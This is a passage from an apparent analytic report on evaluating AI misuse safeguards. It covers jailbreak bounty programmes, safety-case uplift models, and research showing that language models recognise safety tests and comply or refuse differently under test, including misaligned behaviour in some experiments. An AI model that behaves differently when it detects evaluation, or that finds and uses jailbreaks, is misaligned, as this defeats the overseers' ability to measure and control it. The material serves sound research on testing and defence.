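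The figure of 18 is uncertain. Three in 150 is compatible with a rate of about 0.4% to 5.7%, so the judge may have missed between four and 52 successes. If the tester can get more expert time, she should use it on the answers that the judge rejected.

She then has to repeat the check for each system and each attack method. A pooled error rate would hide, for example, that phrase matching was wrong about most answers from the translation attack. If an automated attacker used the judge's scores to guide its search, reviewers should check the judge on the answers that search found, since the judge may have a much lower error rate on ordinary answers.

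### From answers to outcomes

An answer that passes an expert's rubric may still not enable anyone to do anything. To find out whether it does, researchers have to give people a task and see whether they complete it. Hong and colleagues, a different team from the one that pooled jailbreak prompts, reported a randomised trial in February 2026 in which 153 novices worked in a physical laboratory, some with language models and the rest with only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the internet group.

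This result gives no sign that the models helped people finish, but it doesn't rule out a large effect. With groups of nearly equal size, the percentages correspond to four of 77 people in the language-model group and five of 76 in the internet group, so two more successes in the language-model group would have reversed the order. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly ten percentage points in favour of the internet to seven in favour of the models. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

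Scoring each task separately provides more data than scoring only completion of the whole sequence, because someone who fails overall may still succeed at some tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that language models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Because they made this estimate after seeing the data, it is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a finding.

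The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show what newer models would do. Most trials will have this limit, because they take months to run and report, and their models are usually out of date by the time anyone reads the results. The trial also can't show how much a trained biologist would gain, since she would avoid many of the practical mistakes that stop novices and might need help only with the hardest step.

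Still, the low completion rates are a reason to be careful about using written tests to judge practical ability. In Nikolić and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, correctly answered 79% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, where guessing would give 25%. Nearly all the novices failed to finish, even though they had newer models. The comparison is rough because the questions and the laboratory tasks were different. But a novice whose experiment has failed has to work out what to ask, which a multiple-choice test does for them, and then carry out the advice by hand.

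Written tests could also understate the danger, because a rubric usually grades one answer, while a person can describe what went wrong and ask again. A future trial could test the rubric directly by having reviewers use it to score each participant's conversations before learning who succeeded. If high scores didn't predict success, developers would have little reason to rely on the rubric.

Outcomes are easier to measure for fraud. A bank could ask novices to write phishing emails, half using a chatbot and half using only the internet, and send the emails to staff who have agreed to take part in such exercises. If 10% of recipients click on the internet group's emails, the bank would need about 680 recipients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% in the chatbot group. It would also need dozens of writers, because a thousand responses to one person's email would mostly measure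 how well that person writes.

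## Turning attack effort into an estimate of risk

The bank's trial would show how much a chatbot helps novices who can use it freely, but not how many fraudsters would get past a chatbot's safeguards to reach that help. An attack success rate doesn't show this either, because most safeguards can be broken by someone. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works, with little further effort, on nearly any prohibited request. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers found one in every system they tested. If they had recorded only whether they got through, all those systems would look equally weak.

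For biological misuse, expert testers needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak in one leading system as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. That might deter someone who is merely curious, but not someone who has set aside three months for a crime. The time testers need is therefore evidence about risk only when compared with the time the expected attackers would spend.

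The effort needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the type of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, because companies had concentrated their safeguards on the biological requests.

### From hours to expected harm

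Under AISI's principles, developers should finish by writing a justification for relying on their safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through one for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Without safeguards, the developer's AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt lasts more than two weeks. The developer wants to show that the expected harm the assistant adds is below a chosen threshold.

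Specialists first write harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask along one route to the harm. Testers then try to get the model to answer them, and may reword the requests, split them up and take them in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model gives without safeguards.

For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards, which Clymer and colleagues call a safeguard evasion cost curve. One tester might need ten hours for the first request and a few minutes for each one after that, which suggests a universal jailbreak. Another might need three hours for every request. Both could succeed on every request, but the first tester's method would be far more dangerous if it became public.

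The developer evaluates account bans separately, because repeatedly banning testers during the main evaluation would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. Instead, it tells a tester when it would have banned her and adds hours to her total. To decide how many hours to add, it asks another team to get around the identity checks on new accounts. The team can't legally try everything a criminal would, so experts estimate how long the illegal methods would take.

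The developer combines the testers' curves, extends them beyond the hours tested, and enters the result into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Experts supply most of the other inputs. They estimate the number of attempts per year, *a*, the average damage from a success, *D*, and the attackers' willingness to pay, *f*(*t*), which describes how many hours different attackers would invest. They also estimate a time-cost curve, *p*(*t*), which gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after *t* hours. There is one such curve for attackers without the assistant and another for attackers with an unguarded version of it. The expected annual harm is

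*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The integral is the average chance of success across attackers who invest different amounts of time.

The guarded assistant's curve comes from shifting the unguarded one. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded assistant makes *Q* requests per hour of work, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* hours. If evading safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) hours, then

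*p*<sub>guarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

Attackers make the same progress but take longer, so more of them give up before they succeed. The uplift is *R* with the guarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant. (The paper's equation for *R* with no assistant contains the unguarded curve, apparently a misprint.) If evasion takes so long that the assistant slows an attacker down, the formula can give a negative uplift. A sensible attacker would then stop using the assistant, so evaluators should treat the uplift as zero.

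### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 unskilled people a year try to set up a fake investment firm, which requires a website, forged paperwork and scripts for phone calls. Each success costs victims $100,000. A chatbot's developer has decided that the chatbot may add at most $1 million a year to these losses.

With an unguarded chatbot, a fraudster sends one request for every two hours of work. Testers need 90 minutes on average to get a request past the safeguards. The company would have banned them once every ten requests, and the ban team needs five hours to open a new account, which adds 30 minutes per request. Every two hours of work therefore requires two hours of evasion. A fraudster who spends 100 hours gets only as far as he would have in 50 hours with an unguarded chatbot.

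| Hours invested | People | Success with no chatbot | Success with unguarded chatbot | Success with guarded chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 300 | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 200 | 100 | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| 400 | 100 | 8% | 20% | 10% |
| Expected successes | | 14 | 47 | 17 |

The unguarded chatbot adds 33 successes a year and the guarded one adds three. The safeguards reduce the added losses from $3.3 million to $300,000, which is below the threshold.

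Now suppose somebody posts a universal jailbreak that anyone can paste into the chatbot without getting banned. Evasion takes no time, so the guarded chatbot is as useful to fraudsters as the unguarded one, and the added losses return to $3.3 million a year. The testers may have measured correctly how long it takes to find a jailbreak, but that time no longer limits fraudsters who can copy the posted one.

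The damage then depends on how fast the company responds. If it blocks the jailbreak after one month, the chatbot adds about 5.5 successes over the year, or $550,000 in losses. If it takes six months, the added losses are $1.8 million. The company has just under three months to block the jailbreak before the year's added losses reach the threshold.

This calculation assumes that success rates rise on the day somebody posts the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulate a more gradual change, in which attackers who are partway through an attempt continue from where they are. In their simulation, risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month limit as arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on their example settings. If an attacker could cause the harm within a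 few days, the developer probably couldn't respond in time, and they leave that case as an open question.

### Checking the realism of the test

The safety case depends on testers using the requests a novice would need answered. Clymer and colleagues support this with expert assessment. To check it, a second group of experts could write their own list of requests without seeing the first. If testers need five hours to get one list answered and ten minutes for the other, the estimate depends heavily on who wrote the requests. Researchers who run human uplift trials could also record what the novices ask.

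The test's safeguards must also be no stronger than the deployed ones, though the hypothetical developer makes one deliberate change. In deployment, it updates its defences against newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. In that time, a tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests, but a novice could use only a few answers. During the test, the developer therefore also updates the defences each time a tester has had three requests fulfilled. This is fair if experts are right that novices can't benefit from more than three answers a day, but it would be too strict if the attacker were a fraudster who wanted fifty different phishing emails at once. The developer can look for unintended differences by replaying a sample of the attacks on the live product and comparing the results.

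Finally, the testers have to be more competent on average than novices, at least as well equipped, and motivated to succeed. The hypothetical developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards. It pays them a wage plus a bonus for results, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them owns shares in the company, since a shareholder may gain if the model passes. They can use anything a novice could, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets.

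To check competence, the developer could give the testers and some recruited novices an older system with a known weakness, then compare how long each group takes to exploit it. To check motivation, it could raise the reward. If doubling the money soon produces a jailbreak, the earlier result was partly due to low pay. Even if the testers are more competent than attackers on average, that isn't enough when attackers share their methods.

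The safety case also depends on the model behaving the same way in the test as in deployment, and none of these checks would establish that it does.

### Bounty programmes as measurements of effort

A bounty programme pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It can also measure effort if the organiser records how long they spent.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month programme at Anthropic to test prototype classifiers. The researchers invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. Participants had to get answers to ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Using activity logs and participants' own reports, the researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.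 They warn that the self-reports may have made the estimate too high.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. When answers needed only half that detail, four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest. A shorter list of questions could therefore have given a very different result, depending on which ones it kept.

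The estimated total of 4,720 hours averages about 26 hours per active participant, so the testers could easily have missed a jailbreak that takes one person 200 hours to develop. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per hour, although the top reward for a single report was $15,000. The testers were probably not well paid, especially those with rare skills.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's own chatbot. This is much stricter than a product could be, so its result doesn't show how a deployed system would perform. But an implementation error also let some participants receive up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Such an error in a live product would make it weaker than the tested version.

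Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page with the same title as the paper, describes a week-long public demo in February 2025. About 340 people made more than 300,000 attempts to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

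The demo was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them in a live product. In the earlier programme, participants could usually resubmit a report only once after feedback. This difference in feedback may partly explain the different results, so a tester can't conclude that the demo's safeguards were weaker just because someone broke them.

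Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report newer programmes in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They also tested their own implementation of the 2025 design. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in it, taking 27 hours on average by their own estimates. This implementation was tuned to refuse far less ordinary traffic than the prototype, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier one. But it means the prototype's clean result was weak evidence about the security of a version customers could use.

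| Programme | Questions | Estimated hours | Top reward | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | 10 | 4,720 | $15,000 | None |
| February 2025 demo | 8 | 3,700 | $20,000 | One, and one borderline |
| Newest system, January 2026 | 8 | 1,736 | $35,000 | None |

About 198,000 attempts on the newest system revealed one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues define a serious weakness as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of the eight questions. The implementation of the 2025 design had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times as many per attempt.

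One weakness is very little data for a comparison. If weaknesses turned up independently and the newest system were as weak as that implementation, 198,000 attempts would produce one or none about 12% of the time. An intermediate version had two weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, and if the newest system were only as strong as that version, one or none would occur about 48% of the time. The newest system may well be the strongest of them, but the results of this programme alone aren't enough to establish that.

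Bounty participants may also be weaker than the best attackers. They found no universal jailbreak in another intermediate version, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. If an expert thought she had a one-in-ten chance of winning $35,000 for 100 hours of work, her expected pay would be $35 an hour, and she might reasonably take a consulting job instead.

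OpenAI's programmes show how much the rules matter. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got ten questions answered from a clean chat without setting off moderation, and $10,000 to the first team that did this with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but required answers to only five questions. In July 2026, the *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme and raised the prize to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

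A real attacker can use a different jailbreak for each question instead of finding one prompt that works for all of them, so the time needed to win the main prize may overstate the effort he needs. Nobody can infer that effort from the size of the prize either. If $50,000 goes unclaimed, the model may be very hard to break, or few people may have tried. Organisers need to publish the number of participants and the hours they spent, as well as the reward.

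Ongoing programmes can detect when a deployed system becomes easier to break. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* aims to do this, and also gives people one place to report jailbreaks that are already public. It fits Clymer and colleagues' proposal that developers keep measuring after release.

### Whether attackers would use the assistant

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that most evaluations of AI-assisted hacking measure only what a model can do, while risk also depends on whether attackers would adopt the tool and how much harm would follow. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The harm is greater if the tool appeals to capable groups, makes new kinds of attack possible or lets people attack who couldn't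 before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco wrote 100 neutrally worded technical questions that an attacker might ask an assistant during a break-in, and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models answered 90% to 99% of the questions, and 33% to 55% of the answers were correct. The same models complied with 8% to 34% of HarmBench's openly harmful hacking requests.

A tester might call these models safe based on the HarmBench result or dangerous based on the other. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate because the assistants helped people with technical knowledge work somewhat faster, but didn't make attacks much cheaper or allow them on a much larger scale. They expected the risk to rise if models became more accurate or could automate whole stages of an attack. Their judgement is reasonable for question-answering with those older models, but they had no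 measurements of adoption either, so "moderate" is also an expert guess.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that phishing research may have focused on the wrong part of the crime. One industry group saw phishing drop suddenly in 2023 and attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. If so, fraudsters may have been short of websites rather than well-written emails. They also cite an older argument that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Those scammers would have little use for a chatbot that writes flawless emails.

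One reply is that nobody can predict which abilities attackers will find useful, so evaluators should measure many of them as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework probably misses important factors, but argue that researchers with limited time still have to choose what to study. Both points seem right. A broad capability test can be useful for deciding which abilities to examine more closely, as long as nobody presents its score as an estimate of harm.

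Clymer and colleagues' model partly meets the objection, because it includes attackers' willingness to invest time and the damage they would do. But it assumes that the number of attempts is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. Both assumptions could fail for fraud, because a chatbot might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried, or let one fraudster deceive fifty victims at once. If the guarded chatbot in the worked example raised the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,500, expected successes would rise from 17 to 25.5. That is 11.5 more than without a chatbot, and the added losses would be $1.15 million. The chatbot would then exceed the threshold, even though the safeguards and the testers' hours were unchanged.

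### The precision of the final number

The $300,000 in the worked example comes from three added successes, the difference between 17 with the guarded chatbot and 14 without a chatbot. Small errors in either number can change that difference a lot. If a fraudster who spends 200 hours with an unguarded chatbot succeeds 15% of the time instead of 10%, the guarded chatbot's total rises to 22, because 400 hours with it are equivalent to 200 without safeguards. If 6% of fraudsters succeed after 400 hours alone, instead of 8%, the total without a chatbot falls to 12. Few experts could confidently rule out either change, yet together they raise the added losses to $1 million.

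The number of attempts and the damage per success may be even less certain. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the $300,000 estimate becomes a range from about $33,000 to $2.7 million, even if every other input is correct.

Assumptions about how the inputs relate can matter as much as their values. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a scientific project with many steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all the steps of a ten-step project is 0.6%. If an attacker who can get one detailed answer can get them all, as with a universal jailbreak, the chance is 60%. They call their model illustrative and acknowledge that it treats the steps as independent.

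Clymer and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They call their own a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though developers can make all of them conservative. But conservative assumptions compound. If a developer multiplies five inputs together and each is twice its true value, the risk estimate will be 32 times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations like this could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

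They still think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, which seems right if developers use it mainly for comparisons. In a relative comparison between two sets of safeguards, the number of attempts and the damage per success are the same for both and cancel out, provided the choice of safeguards doesn't affect how many people try. Developers need much more confidence in those inputs if they use the model to claim that the risk is below a fixed threshold.

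For that claim, a developer should publish a range and say which inputs it measured and which it asked experts to guess. The experts should make their estimates separately, before they learn the testers' results. The developer should report how far the experts disagreed and the smallest change that would push the result over the threshold. In the worked example, better evidence about how many people attempt the fraud would probably narrow the range more than another thousand hours of red teaming.

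## Checking whether the model behaves differently under test

Suppose a tester asks the email assistant to forge an invoice from "Example Company" to "victim@test.com". A fraudster would name a real supplier and a real customer. The placeholder names make the request look like a test, so the model may answer it differently. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) say they use "awareness" only to describe what a model's responses suggest, and don't intend a comparison with human awareness.

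### Two opposite errors

A model may refuse more often when a request looks like a safety test. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of the harmful requests it treats as tests and 70% of other harmful requests. If it treats 80% of test requests and 5% of real misusers' requests as tests, it will refuse 90% of requests in the test but only about 71% of those from real misusers, so the attack success rate will be 10% in the test and about 29% in real use.

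A model may also comply because it takes the request for fiction or an exercise. If the chatbot answers 40% of the harmful requests it treats as exercises and 10% of the others, the same recognition rates give a success rate of 34% in the test and 11.5% in real use, so here the test overstates the danger.

If a test cue makes the model comply more often, the overstatement matters less when attackers can copy the cue. A forger who learns that the model will write a transcript for "Test University" can ask for one and change the name afterwards, so a conservative test should count this as a real weakness. The extra compliance is misleading mainly in a representative test, or when the answer is useless outside the fiction. Extra refusals are misleading in both kinds of test, because attackers have no reason to copy a cue that gets them refused.

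Kaur points out that if a model follows a single policy once it infers that it is under test, there is a limit to how much evidence tests can provide, however many are run. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of recognising the test and refusing everything. Even a million refusals could then lower the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of five at most, because an unsafe model would produce them at least a fifth of the time.

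### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models' scores in that study reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same ability.

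In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge whether its own transcripts came from tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning mostly cited the format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, also attributes most of the ability to recognise tests to sensitivity to benchmark formats.

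OpenAI's evaluations in this comparison covered mathematics, coding, exploiting loopholes in tasks, and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. None of them tested misuse. GPT-5.2 might do much worse at distinguishing a tester's phishing request from a fraudster's.

Classifying a transcript on request is also different from raising the possibility of a test unprompted. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised that possibility 10% to 15% of the time in audits of its behaviour, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives rates of 60% for Kimi K2.6 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, in scenarios that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a rise from 2% to 20.6%, but it occurred within one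 experimental training run, not across released models.

Those figures come from tests of what models do on their own initiative. For misuse requests, Abdelnabi and Salem found that three open models mentioned the possibility of a test in 7% to 23% of their answers to a sample from HarmBench. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from 12.6% to 51.8% across several models and sets of harmful requests. In the OLMo 3 family, the rate was similar after the first two stages of post-training and much higher after a third, which used reinforcement learning. Testers therefore can't assume that a check on one version of a model holds for the next.

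Official assessments have become more cautious. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models now distinguish tests from deployment more often, which makes testing before release harder. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an Anthropic system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, from the same year. According to the card, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being under test so often. UK AISI also raises increasing evaluation awareness as a concern when discussing its sabotage tests of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Again, these concerns arose from alignment tests, so a misuse tester has to check separately whether awareness changes how a model answers harmful requests.

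### Effects on answers to harmful requests

Abdelnabi and Salem wrote 150 pairs of harmful requests, such as forging an academic transcript. One request in each pair named a real institution and the other an obviously invented one. They also identified internal activity that accompanied statements about testing, and edited each model to strengthen or weaken that activity. Changing a model's internal activity to alter its behaviour is called steering. The table shows how often the models carried out the requests.

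| Model | Institution | Unedited | Less awareness | More awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Invented | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Invented | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

All three unedited models complied nearly twice as often when the institution was invented as when it was real. A test with placeholder names could therefore overstate how often they would help a forger. But a forged transcript from "Test University" is less harmful than one from a real university, so some of the difference may be reasonable.

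The edits affected the models differently. Reducing test awareness made Qwen3 comply about twice as often, which suggests that ordinary tests understate its risk, but it made the other two models comply less. Qwen3 also complied slightly more when its awareness was increased, so the edits may have affected its refusals in some other way. The researchers counted any non-empty call to a document-writing tool as compliance, regardless of the document's quality. When they instead used a judge to score HarmBench answers, they found no significant change.

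The effect may also depend on which kind of test the model's reasoning describes. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, collected 500 answers from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they prompted the most mentions of testing. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it described a test of abilities such as following instructions, and 79.8% when it described a test of willingness to refuse. These differences may not be causal, because a more blatant request could prompt both a refusal and a mention of testing.

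The researchers took reasoning that didn't mention testing, replaced one sentence with a statement about a test, and let the model continue. The refusal rate was 21.9 percentage points lower when the statement described a test of following complex instructions than when it described a test of the ability to refuse. This is good evidence that this model's refusals depend on the kind of test mentioned in its reasoning. It doesn't show how much either statement changes refusals compared with no mention of a test, because the experiment compared the two only with each other and with a general statement that the user was testing the model.

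Feng and colleagues raise a more basic problem with steering. They fixed the activity of selected neurons in QwQ-32B at the levels seen when the model wasn't discussing a test. This lowered refusals even for requests where the model didn't mention testing either before or after the change. With 30,000 neurons fixed, the refusal rate for these requests fell from 56.5% to 46.4%. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 54.5%.

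They estimate that only 4% to 10% of the overall fall in refusals happened because the model made fewer statements about testing, and the margin of error includes zero. About half of the fall came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusal. Unstated awareness accounts for at most the remaining 39% to 47%, which also includes other internal changes. So when steering reduces awareness and a model then refuses less, the steering may have weakened its refusals directly. The same doubt applies to Abdelnabi and Salem's edits and to a similar result about misalignment rather than misuse. In that result, described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, suppressing some test-related features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced its talk of testing and increased its misaligned behaviour.

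Across the 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, models that were better at detecting tests tended to be less affected by how a harmful request was framed (a correlation of −0.79). This is mildly reassuring, because it shows that a model can be good at recognising tests without changing its answers much. But all the experiments on harmful requests used open models of moderate size, and the direction of the effect differed between experiments, so a tester can't apply a standard correction to her result.

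### Checking the test items

The easiest check is to mix test requests with real ones, remove their labels, and ask a model and several people to identify the tests. They should also say how they recognized each one, so that the tester can fix it. The real requests have to come from attempted misuse, because if they come from ordinary conversations, the sorters can succeed just by separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Like other tests that need real attack traffic, this check usually requires the developer's help.

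Suppose the sorters see 100 pairs and pick the real request in 52. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 62%. A different model may notice cues that these sorters missed. Even if the sorters can tell the requests apart, that doesn't show that the model under test would change its answers.

Adding background detail may not make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found, in tests of misaligned behaviour by agents, that this awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. If the same holds for misuse, a tester who asks a model to forge an invoice should check that someone would plausibly want that invoice before adding emails from invented colleagues.

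Another approach is to build the test from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Rates of evaluation awareness in these replies were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The method also predicted whether types of prohibited content would become more or less common after a release. Among types whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused problems before.

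However, the predicted rate was 21 times too low for one behaviour, in which the model used a browser as a calculator and acted as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the real product. When they simulated software tools for coding agents, they gave the simulator the original files and records. Another model then had to pick the real run from each pair, and it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

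For misuse, the larger limitation is that the old conversations contain only what people sent to the old model. As with any fixed list, the messages don't change when the new model refuses, and they may include no rare attacks. Outsiders also can't access OpenAI's records. Using the public WildChat dataset instead raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which may still be good enough for comparing models.

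A tester without logs can send the same request at several levels of realism. She could ask for an invoice from "Example Company", then from a plausible invented supplier, then from that supplier within a long email thread. The harm should stay constant, so both companies should be invented. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment settings for alignment tests, and misuse testers could use a similar one.

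If the model refuses 95% of requests at the lowest level of realism, 88% at the next and 80% at the highest, the test cues are probably raising the refusal rate. The rate for real requests could be even lower, so 80% is not a reliable estimate of it. If all three rates are the same, either the cues make no difference or the model recognises even the most realistic version as a test.

### Reading the reasoning and internal signals

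A tester who can see the model's reasoning can search it for remarks about testing and report how often the model complies with and without them. In Zhuang and Aranguri's data, the model complied 55.3% of the time overall and 65.3% of the time when it didn't mention a test. The higher figure is the more cautious estimate of attack success. Because some requests prompted many more of these remarks than others, the tester should also compare answers with and without them for the same request.

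If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* says that Anthropic's Mythos behaved as if aware of a test without showing any sign of this in its reasoning. Researchers therefore also look for internal signals, often with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri proposes using logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next word.

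Heidari and colleagues found a usable internal signal in all six open models they studied, but it was a poor predictor of whether a model would mention a test on a given prompt. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of them it was no higher than for a randomly chosen signal. The probe and the model's statements may measure different things, or the probe may partly detect format. The researchers assessed it by comparing ordinary chats with questions from an honesty benchmark, which differ in many ways besides whether they are tests.

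A tester with access to the weights can also use steering to reduce the signal, then rerun the test. Given Feng and colleagues' results, she should compare the outcome with that of an equally large random change, and treat any fall in refusals as a warning rather than a measurement of deployment behaviour. She could also try her checks on a model deliberately trained to behave differently under test, as a positive control.

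### Classifiers and account bans

Evaluation awareness is mainly a problem for measurements of the model's own refusals. A classifier that screens incoming messages is a separate program, so its decisions don't depend on whether the model recognises a test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a set of harmless requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of these refusals. A tester who records only the total refusal rate can't tell how much of it the model's awareness of the test might have affected.

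Classifiers can still respond to artificial wording, as the detector built on AdvBench prompts might. A language model used as a classifier may also treat obvious test material differently. If the model being tested refuses because it recognises a test, a filter that screens its answers doesn't get a fair test, because it receives no harmful answers to block. The tester can avoid this problem by sending the filter harmful answers from a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

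Account bans depend on usage records and the staff who review them, so whether the model recognises a test matters little unless its refusals trigger a review. But the reviewers may recognise the test themselves. If all the testers sign up from one company's email domain on the same morning, the reviewers may leave them alone or ban them all at once. For a fair test of bans, the testers should open accounts as ordinary customers do, and the reviewers shouldn't know which accounts are theirs.

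## Comparing test results with observed misuse

Staff who review accounts for bans see real misusers as well as testers. Their records can show whether attackers behave as a tester assumed, which she can't learn by refining the test alone. If she assumed that attackers were lone fraudsters pasting jailbreaks into a chat window, but the company keeps banning organised groups that run coding agents, her threat model was wrong, however carefully she ran the test.

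Predictive validity is the degree to which a test's results predict what happens later. An attack success rate is a substitute measure, because people who read it usually care about harm outside the test. Similarly, in medicine, a drug may lower blood pressure, but doctors want to know whether it prevents strokes. Kaur points out that a substitute measure supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned.

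A threat model gains support if investigators later find the attackers, routes and requests it predicted, provided the predictions were specific. The grid for the email assistant began with 648 combinations, and a grid that large will include many incidents by luck. To make her predictions more specific, the tester could divide 100 points among the combinations in advance, according to where she expects misuse, and later count the points she gave to the combinations where misuse occurred.

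Checking success rates against incident counts is harder. If one chatbot has five times as many recorded frauds as another, it may be easier to misuse, it may have more customers, or its reviewers may be more alert.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

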